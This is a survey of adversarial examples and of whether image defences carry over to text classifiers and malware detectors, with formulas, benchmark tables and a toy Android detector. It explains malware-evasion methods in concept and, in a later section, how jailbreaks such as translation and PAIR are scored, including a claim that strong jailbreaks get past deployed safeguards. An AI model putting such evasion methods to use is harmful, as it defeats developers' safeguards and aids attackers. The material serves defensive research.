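# Which adversarial-robustness defences carry over between images, text and malware

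## Adversarial examples and what it means for a defence to carry over

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong without changing the input's meaning or function. Most research on these examples and on defences against them has dealt with image classifiers. Models that read text or inspect software have the same weakness, and in security attackers have a clearer motive to exploit it. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) that few people have a reason to fool an image classifier, while ransomware developers earn nothing unless their files get past antivirus products.

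A digital photograph of a cat is stored as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255, which record the red, green and blue at each pixel. If every number is shifted by no more than 8, in the right pattern, a classifier may label the image "dog", though a person still sees the same cat. A model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones might classify "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" correctly, but get it wrong when "terrific" replaces "superb". Similarly, a malware author can append strings of text to the end of a program file so that the detector classes it as harmless, even though the program runs exactly as before.

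### Small steps and whole words

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Pixel values are close enough to continuous that an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker can then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recompute the gradient and repeat, and the result is a valid image after every step.

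Text and programs can't be changed gradually as pixel values can, because nothing lies halfway between "superb" and the next word in the dictionary. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with API calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. ReadFile performs a different operation from WriteFile on the same medium, and RegSetValueEx performs a similar operation on a different medium, but neither is close to WriteFile in the way that 101 is close to 100. Replacing WriteFile with either call would probably also change what the program does, and an arbitrary change to one byte of an instruction can make the program crash.

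Models convert words and instructions into embeddings, which are vectors of real numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those vectors. But a small step away from one word's vector usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Length is another complication, because an image classifier resizes or crops its input to a fixed grid, whereas programs range from several kilobytes to several gigabytes, and an attacker can make them longer.

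### Measuring the size of a change

A defence has to specify its allowed changes, which are the alterations it assumes an attacker can make. For images, this is nearly always a limit on a norm, a measure of the overall size of a change. If an attacker changes four pixel values from 100 each to 103, 100, 96 and 100, the norm is calculated from the differences, which are 3, 0, −4 and 0.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, here 4.
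- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5.
- The L0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2.
- The L1 norm, which matters for one result below, adds up the sizes of the differences, here 7.

A change can be small by one of these measures and very large by another. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes, is made up of 3,072 numbers. If all of them change by 8, the L-infinity distance is 8 and the L0 distance is 3,072. If a single black pixel turns white, the L-infinity distance is 255 and the L0 distance is 3.

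For text and files the usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. "A good film" and "a very good film" are one word apart. Adding the byte 99 to the front of the file 10, 20, 30, 40 gives 99, 10, 20, 30, 40. The edit distance is 1, but every position now holds a different value, so a norm that compares the files position by position would count the whole file as changed. Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning, since "a good film" and "a bad film" are also one word apart.

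### Adversarial training and PGD

The most durable defence on images is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which for n training images reads:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

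Here xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ is its correct label and δᵢ is the change to it. The model's parameters are θ, the loss is L, and S is the set of allowed changes δ. The inner part looks for the allowed change that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss on average. If the loss stays small for every δ in S, no allowed change can fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S.

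Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent or PGD. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps moving up reaches 108 after four iterations, and the projection Π stops it from going higher.

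PGD might miss a much worse change elsewhere in the set. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, which is good evidence that other searches using the same gradients would do little better. But this evidence is about continuous inputs. Both formulas add a small δ to x, and the sum has no obvious meaning when x is a sentence or a program.

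### The record on images

A defence can look strong because the attack against it was weak, so the standard check is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them looked strong because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. Adversarial examples still existed near the original inputs, but the search could not find them. Once the attack worked around the broken gradients, six of the seven kept a robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) of between 0 and 9%. The seventh lost only part of its robustness. Adversarial training in Mądry's form kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, about what its inventors had claimed.

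Researchers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but this helped less than hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had already been evaluated this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, but they had to analyse each defence separately, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

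A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines a model's internal readings of an image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62%, but their adaptive attack reduced this to 11%. These are corrected figures, because an earlier version of the paper had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. According to the paper, adversarial training, methods that compute a certificate, and randomized smoothing have held up. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no allowed change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. Randomized smoothing obtains a probabilistic certificate by classifying many randomly altered copies of the input and taking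 the majority answer.

Progress since 2017 has come largely from refining adversarial training. The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks this progress, and its paper, *RobustBench*, sets AutoAttack as the common test and invites adaptive evaluations from outside. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The table gives Bunzel's figures for the best AutoAttack score in each category, the same model's accuracy on unaltered images, and the accuracy of the best undefended model.

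| Images and allowed change | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The method takes an adversarially trained model and replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. This operation has a zero gradient around the average, which is a reason for some caution about the scores. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model as first on CIFAR-10, with an AutoAttack score of 73.71%. A possible reason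 is that the leaderboard uses the best known robust accuracy, which takes account of adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack, according to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that other model on 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also trained many smaller models to estimate how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power, and found that it should level off near 90%. A small test with human viewers suggested that this is because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label; people also scored only about 90% on them. One picture of a horse, for instance, had changed enough that people disagreed with the label "horse". So even on images, where a limit of 8/255 is considered harmless, the norm allows some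 changes that invalidate the label it is meant to preserve, and a model that "fails" on such a picture has arguably made no mistake.

### Robustness to one change and not another

A defence that works against one kind of change to an image can fail against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and it reached 71.0% robust accuracy against them. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between an L-infinity change and an L1 change, accuracy fell to 16.4%. With a choice between L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts, it fell to 8.7%. A slightly rotated cat is still clearly a cat, so rotation meets the requirement of semantic preservation, that an altered input keep what matters about it, but the defence had not allowed for it.

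Part of the conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. A tiny L-infinity change can alter all the weak features at once and reverse their correlation with the label, but it cannot flip the strong feature. An L1 change can flip the strong feature, but doing so uses up the whole allowed change and leaves the weak features intact. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attack but not the L1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can have an error rate below 50%, the rate it would get by always giving the same answer.

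The conflict is milder on real images. A model trained on both L-infinity and L1 changes kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between them, compared with the 66.2% possible without any conflict. Training on L-infinity changes together with rotations and shifts gave 65.7%, but this dropped to 56.0% when the attacker blended the two in one image. A defender can therefore protect against more kinds of change with a moderate loss of accuracy, provided the defender anticipates them. The problem remains, though. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the failure to transfer between kinds of attack among the main limits of adversarial training.

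### Four tests for a defence in a new field

The image record suggests what to ask of a defence that someone has moved to another kind of input.

1. Can the defence be defined for the new input? PGD needs gradients, small steps and a norm, and smoothing needs a way to alter an input at random. Someone has to find a counterpart for each of these in words or bytes, and the counterpart may protect against something quite different from the original.

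2. Does it help against realisable examples? A model works in feature space, the numbers that it reads, such as pixel values, word vectors or counts extracted from a file. Attackers of a malware detector have to work in problem space, among the real objects behind those numbers. A realisable example is an adversarial example that corresponds to a real, working object, which for a program means at the least that it still runs and does its job. A detector could resist every small change to its feature vector and gain little, if hardly any of those vectors belong to a working program or if the working programs that matter lie further away.

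3. Does it survive an adaptive attack? The lesson from images applies to language models as well: Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke twelve recent defences against malicious prompts, most of them with an attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted result) above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

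4. What does it cost on ordinary inputs? On images the price is considerable. Bunzel compared the robust models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design and found that they lost 3.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average in the mildest category, CIFAR-10 with L2 changes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons rest on a related design; with exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. For a malware detector the same kind of loss would mean more harmless programs blocked, more malware let through, or both.

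## What counts as the same input in images, text and programs

A change preserves semantics if a photograph still shows a person the same thing, a sentence still means the same to a reader, or a program still does the same job. No formula captures any of these criteria exactly, so a defence relies on a measurable substitute, such as a norm or a count of changed words. Any guarantee it gives is only as good as the match between that substitute and the real criterion.

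Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, proposed a definition that covers many kinds of input at once. An altered input x′ is an adversarial version of x if

$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \le \gamma$$

Here f is the classifier and y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The researcher chooses d, a measure of difference suited to the domain, and γ, the largest difference allowed. If d is a norm, this is the usual definition for images.

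In a few domains d can be exact. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and a standard table lists which groups stand for the same building block of a protein. Several often do, and exchanging one for another leaves the protein unchanged. Kuleshov and colleagues allowed only such exchanges and still reduced the accuracy of a network that recognises stretches of mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9%. Photographs, sentences and programs have no comparable table of interchangeable parts.

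### Human perception and the norm

For photographs, the standard is what a person sees, and the size of a change measured by a norm is a poor substitute. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They also added imperceptible random noise to the original photograph, with the same L2 norm as the first change. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but a limit on the L2 norm allows both changes or neither. The same problem arises with any small object, because an attacker can cover it by changing a few pixels.

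A better measure of distance would be very hard to find. If a distance always placed a picture closer to every picture with the same true label than to any picture with a different one, anyone could use it to classify a new picture without error by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying the pictures perfectly, and a defender who could do that would need no defence. The argument does not depend on the inputs being pictures, so it also applies to distances between sentences or files.

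### Human judgement of altered sentences

Two images with different pixel values can look identical, but a reader can always tell two different sentences apart. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore set out four requirements that an attack on text may have to meet, and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

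- Meaning: "a winter's day" changes it.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" breaks it.
- Overlap: the altered text must share most of its characters with the original, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- Non-suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" may make a reader suspect tampering.

Which constraints apply to an attacker's changes depends on the setting. People who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind, so the attacker doesn't need to avoid suspicion. A change that preserves meaning can still change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task that involves telling modern from early modern English.

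Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They ran TextFooler against BERT, a widely used language model, and GeneticAttack against an older type of network, using 1,000 texts from each collection of reviews. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The changes also increased the number of errors found by LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

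Earlier checks were more lenient. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, two judges per task rated altered sentences as similar to the originals, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

To test how much TextFooler's success depended on changing a text's meaning, "Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" kept the attack's search method but tightened its similarity limits until people agreed that the meaning was preserved. It also rejected any replacement that added a grammar error. The table gives the average meaning rating and the attack success rate against BERT before and after these changes.

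| Reviews | Meaning, before | Meaning, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences about films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

A weak search does not explain the drop. Under the same strict limits, GeneticAttack's search used about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's, but its success rate on the MR sentences was only 12.0%. BERT was therefore far more robust to synonym replacement than the original figures suggested. However, the limits are based on distances between vectors, so they probably also exclude some harmless replacements. The experiment also did not test freer rewording of whole sentences.

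Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study, with 378 participants, nine word-replacement attacks and three sets of reviews. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time, marking each as positive or negative and saying whether they thought a computer had altered it. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the disagreement over altered texts, and the rest is ordinary disagreement about reviews. They suspected alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

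The attacks differed widely in how often participants still chose the original label. For BAE and CLARE, they chose it only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly below the figure for unaltered texts. TextFooler's result is compatible with the poor ratings that Morris and colleagues collected, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly negative. When participants compared TextFooler's texts with the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at 2.47 out of 4. It is fair to expect a classifier of positive and negative reviews to withstand many of these texts, but a translation system should not treat them as the same input as the originals.

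Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of altered words and the share of texts that kept their label. Limiting the number of changed words, as a norm limits changes to an image, therefore does little to protect the label. Automatic grammar checks are a weak substitute for human readers. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported them in about 40%. Morris and colleagues had recommended automatic checking because grammar follows rules.

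### Unchanged behaviour in programs

No general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike, even though behaviour seems a firmer standard for programs than meaning does for text. Researchers can use only changes that preserve behaviour by construction, such as adding bytes that the program never reads or code that never runs. Otherwise they have to test the altered program, and the tests vary in quality.

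Many studies of Android malware check only that the altered app installs. *DroidBreaker* (2026) calls this weak evidence, since an app that installs may still crash or fail to do its job when run. In a stricter test described in *Tarallo* (2025), researchers ran each original and altered program five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing malware. Behaviour matched in 89% of cases, and some of the differences may be due to chance, because programs don't do exactly the same thing on every run. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) compares the sequences of API calls that two programs make in the same sandbox, but notes that even identical sequences can't guarantee equivalence, because some malware calls different functions in different environments.

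### From features back to working programs

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) combines these requirements in a formal account. It starts from the feature mapping φ, which turns a real object z into the vector of numbers x = φ(z) that the model reads. An attacker who knows which vector would fool the model usually can't run the mapping backwards to obtain a program. Many programs share the same vector, and some vectors match no program at all, such as one that records a call to a function without the component that the function needs.

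Neither the mapping from pixels to a network's internal features nor the mapping from a program to its features can be inverted. The image mapping is differentiable, so a gradient search such as PGD still works. A program's features often record whether something is present, which gives the mapping no useful gradient, so the attacker has to change the program itself and see how its features change.

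An attack in problem space is a sequence of changes T that turns z into T(z) and satisfies four conditions:

1. Available transformations: each change is one that the attacker can actually make, such as adding code without removing any.
2. Preserved semantics: z and T(z) give the same result on every test in a chosen set. Pierazzi and colleagues define sameness by tests because full equivalence is undecidable.
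3. Plausibility: T(z) looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: T(z) survives any ordinary clean-up before the model reads it, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A that the attacker expects.

Their comparison of published attacks shows how differently these conditions apply. The table covers four of those attacks, the last of them their own.

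| | Changed pixels in an image | Changed words or characters in a text | Bytes added to the end of a Windows program | Code added to an Android app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved semantics | Limit on a norm | Similar characters or words of similar meaning | Added bytes leave the malicious code untouched | Added code never runs |
| Plausibility | Limit on a norm | Short edit distance and a user study | Not considered | Code comes from real apps; altered apps install and start |
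| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | Not considered | Fails if a filter removes redundant bytes | Withstands removal of redundant code |

For images, a single limit on how much the pixels may change has to ensure both that the picture still shows the same thing and that it looks natural. Padding a Windows program, by contrast, is certain to preserve its function, but the padding may be easy to notice and remove.

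The attacker looks for the sequence of changes that minimises

$$f_t(\varphi(T(z))) = f_t(x + \delta + \eta)$$

where f_t drops below zero when the model gives the attacker's target label t. The vector δ is the change in features that the attacker wanted. The vector η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the altered object has to satisfy the four conditions.

A toy detector shows how side effects arise. It adds up the weights below for the features present in an Android app and reports malware if the total is above zero. Suppose the attacker wants to add the feature "displays a map", which is common in harmless apps. A working map component also needs the user's location and a server that supplies the maps.

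| Feature | Weight | Original app | Intended vector | Working app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the contact list | +1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Displays a map | −3.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests the location | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacts an outside server | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Here δ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and η is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The intended vector would pass as harmless, but the detector still catches the working app. Side effects can also help the attacker. If the map component came with a settings screen weighted −1.0, the total would be −0.2 and the app would get through. Side effects also depend on the program that receives the component. An app that already contacted an outside server would have one fewer side effect.

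Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object is possible only if some permitted change to its feature vector would fool the model. A proof that no such change exists therefore rules out attacks with real programs too, provided it covers every feature change a real program can produce, including side effects. They also prove the converse, but only under the strong assumption that the attacker can produce any permitted feature change through valid changes to the object. This is roughly true of images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but seldom of software. Some feature vectors that fool a malware detector are therefore no threat in themselves, although training on them may still be useful.

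Their own experiment showed the risk of judging a defence by its feature space. From about 170,000 Android apps they trained DREBIN, a detector that adds up weighted features much as the toy one does, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They then added code from harmless apps to the malware that each detector had caught. Excluding apps on which the alteration software failed, every altered app got past the detector. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but counting those changes overstated the protection, because by measures such as size the altered apps differed little from those that had evaded DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. The main evidence that the altered apps still worked is that the added code was designed never to run. The researchers also installed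 and started the apps but could not test every function. They mention monotonic detectors, in which added features can never make a program look safer, as a possible defence.

### Allowed changes that are too narrow or too wide

If a defender's set of allowed changes is too narrow, an attacker can use changes outside it that still leave the input effectively the same. A set that is too wide includes changes that alter the correct answer, and the defence then requires the model to ignore them.

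A classifier of film reviews should label "The film was good" and "This movie was excellent" as favourable, and "The film was not good" as unfavourable. The negation adds one word to the first sentence, while the rewording replaces three. A defence that guarantees the same answer for every one-word change therefore gets the negation wrong and does not cover the rewording. Raising the limit to three words covers the rewording but admits many more reversals of meaning, so no limit on edit distance can include the rewording and exclude the negation.

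The same conflict occurs on a larger scale in program files. Adding 5,000 unused bytes to the end of a program gives an edit distance of 5,000 but doesn't change what the program does. Changing one byte of an instruction can reverse a condition, so that the program deletes files when the user clicks "no" instead of "yes". A detector guaranteed to give the same verdict after any 100 bytes are changed could still be fooled by the padded file, and it would have to give the same verdict on a harmless program and a destructive one that differed by only a few bytes. A better guarantee would specify the kind of change, such as changes to any number of bytes in a region that the program never reads.

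Researchers have paid much more attention to sets that are too narrow than to sets that are too wide. Tramèr and colleagues measured the second error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1. One published model was certified to classify 87% of the test images correctly under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. They altered digits within that limit to try to make a person read a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results.

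An automated method altered 37 of 100 digits enough that at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The same was true of 88% of the digits that one of the researchers altered by hand. The certified model kept the original label for 96% of the automated examples, but its label matched the people's on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the 50 examples made by hand. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but the assumption that a change of up to 0.4 leaves a digit the same was wrong.

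Adversarial training caused the same problem. When changes of up to 0.3 made people read digits differently, a network trained with PGD against changes of that size agreed with them on none of the digits, while an undefended network agreed on 33%. Models did worse on this test as they became more robust by the usual measure, and the effect appeared even in models trained against changes smaller than 0.1.

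Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because the test images are too uniform. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and ambiguous shapes between two digits are rare. A crude feature, such as the number of bright pixels, can predict the digit 8 fairly well, even after large changes to the image, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models less likely to ignore real differences, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

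MNIST is an extreme case, since a limit of 0.4 allows changes of about 102 steps on the 0–255 scale, while the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps. However, some CIFAR-10 defences have aimed to withstand changes of up to 32 steps, and Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 steps reliably misled human labellers.

### Useful answers as the test of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The altered prompt doesn't have to look natural, because the attacker types it and has no human reader to deceive. But it must produce a harmful answer that the attacker can use, just as altered malware must still do its job.

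Many evaluations have left this requirement out and counted any answer that was not a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, looked again at a jailbreak that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic, with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. Its answers turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers, and a language model scores each response:

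$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1. The other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing gets (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5, and a refusal gets 0. The researchers compared this score and several older methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48, whereas StrongREJECT was off by 0.01 on average. A defence can therefore look much worse than it is if an evaluation counts every answer as a successful attack.

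Part of the gap arises because jailbreaks can make models less capable. Souly and colleagues showed this by testing 37 jailbreaks in two experiments designed to exclude the effect of refusals. They applied the jailbreaks to forbidden requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers. This offers limited protection, because an attacker can try many jailbreaks. With the best one for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models in the study.

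Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, which have known answers, and then used eight jailbreaks to get round the refusals. They define the jailbreak tax as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. LLaMA 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, had a tax of up to 91%, a relative drop in accuracy that would leave about 8% of the model's answers correct. Other methods, such as filling the prompt with many examples of compliance, reduced accuracy by almost nothing. There was no clear relationship between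 a jailbreak's success rate and its tax.

Because these refusals could be seen as artificial, the researchers also reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse most of them. As a control, they used problems about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects. PAIR and a related method got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% relative to the control.

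In these tests, jailbreaks reduced the capabilities of larger LLaMA models at least as much as those of smaller ones, but in newer tests on Claude, more capable models lost less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses remained on tasks that need a lot of reasoning and, in a preliminary test, on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The strongest attacks can already get past deployed safeguards without a meaningful loss of capability, and the paper advises developers not to rely on such losses when they argue that a model is safe.

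## Early image defences tried on app features, text and program traces

The first attempts to protect malware detectors and text classifiers from adversarial examples mostly used methods from image research. Three experiments from 2019 tested these defences on features of Android apps, on news articles and reviews, and on records of the requests running programs made to Windows. Most of the defences did badly, but researchers had already broken several of them on images, so a failure on malware or text doesn't show that the defence became less effective outside images.

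### Four defences on Android permissions

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compared four defences on a neural network. The network's input is a row of ones and zeros, each showing whether an app has a particular feature, such as permission to send text messages.

One of the four was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had proposed for images in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts its raw scores z into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a number T, the temperature:

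$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a detector gives an app a score of 4 for "malware" and 0 for "harmless". At a temperature of 1 the probability of malware is 98.2%, and at a temperature of 10 it is 59.9%. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training example. The defender then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels, and uses it at a temperature of 1. The probabilities carry more information than a label does (a handwritten 7 may get a 20% probability of being a 1), and the hope was that a network trained on them would react less sharply to small changes.

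Random feature removal sets randomly chosen input features to zero, both in training and in use. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, explained it with pixels but considered malware from the start, so it was never purely an image defence. In the notation of *HashTran-DNN* (2018), an input with n features loses ⌈n × p⌉ of them, where p varies at random from one input to the next. With 330 features and a p of 0.3, 99 features become zero. The attacker doesn't know which ones, so they can't compute the gradient of the exact model that will classify the app.

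The ensemble combined a wide, shallow network, a narrow one with eight layers, and a small one. An app that fools one of them might not fool the others.

For adversarial training, Podschwadt and Takabi used the same min-max formula that is used for images. They allowed only vectors of zeros and ones that keep the malware working, and searched among them by taking gradient steps and then rounding every value to 0 or 1.

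The comparison used only 398 apps, half of them malware, with 330 features that record permissions. A quarter of the apps, including about 50 malicious ones, served as the test set, so a single malicious app changes a result by about two percentage points. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that each detector accepted as harmless.

| Change to the malware | No defence | Distillation | Random removal | Ensemble | Adversarial training |
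|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 12.0 | 85.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Features added, chosen by gradient (JSMA) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 |
| Gradient steps, rounded to 0 or 1 | 100 | 100 | 13.7 | 100 | 7.8 |
| Features added by a generative network | 77.1 | 95.8 | 100 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Features removed, chosen by gradient | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Features removed, chosen at random | 100 | 100 | 86.3 | 100 | 100 |

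Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) had adapted JSMA, an image attack, to apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. The adapted attack can only add features, and in this test it could add at most 25. Every altered app got past the undefended detector and three of the defences. Adversarial training cut the evasion rate to 27.5%, or about 14 apps.

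Random removal also let 85.6% of unaltered malware through. Neighbouring pixels usually show nearly the same thing as a blanked one, but a deleted permission has no such backup. A zero also already means that the app lacks the feature, so removal probably made malware look like an app that requests few permissions. Even the good results for random removal are hard to trust, because the detector missed far less malware under one of the attacks than under no attack.

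Adversarial training failed against attacks that remove features, but these attacks may be hard to carry out on real malware. Adding a permission takes one more line in the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs, whereas removing one may stop the malware from working. The attacker would then have to find another way to do the same job. Podschwadt and Takabi included these attacks only for completeness, and they altered rows of ones and zeros rather than the apps themselves, so nobody knows how many of the stripped-down apps would have run. The generative attack is more worrying because it only adds features and still succeeded 62.5% of the time. Against the undefended detector, it changed about 164 features per app, half of the total, while JSMA changed about 14. Adversarial training seems to have protected mainly against attacks that add a modest number of features.

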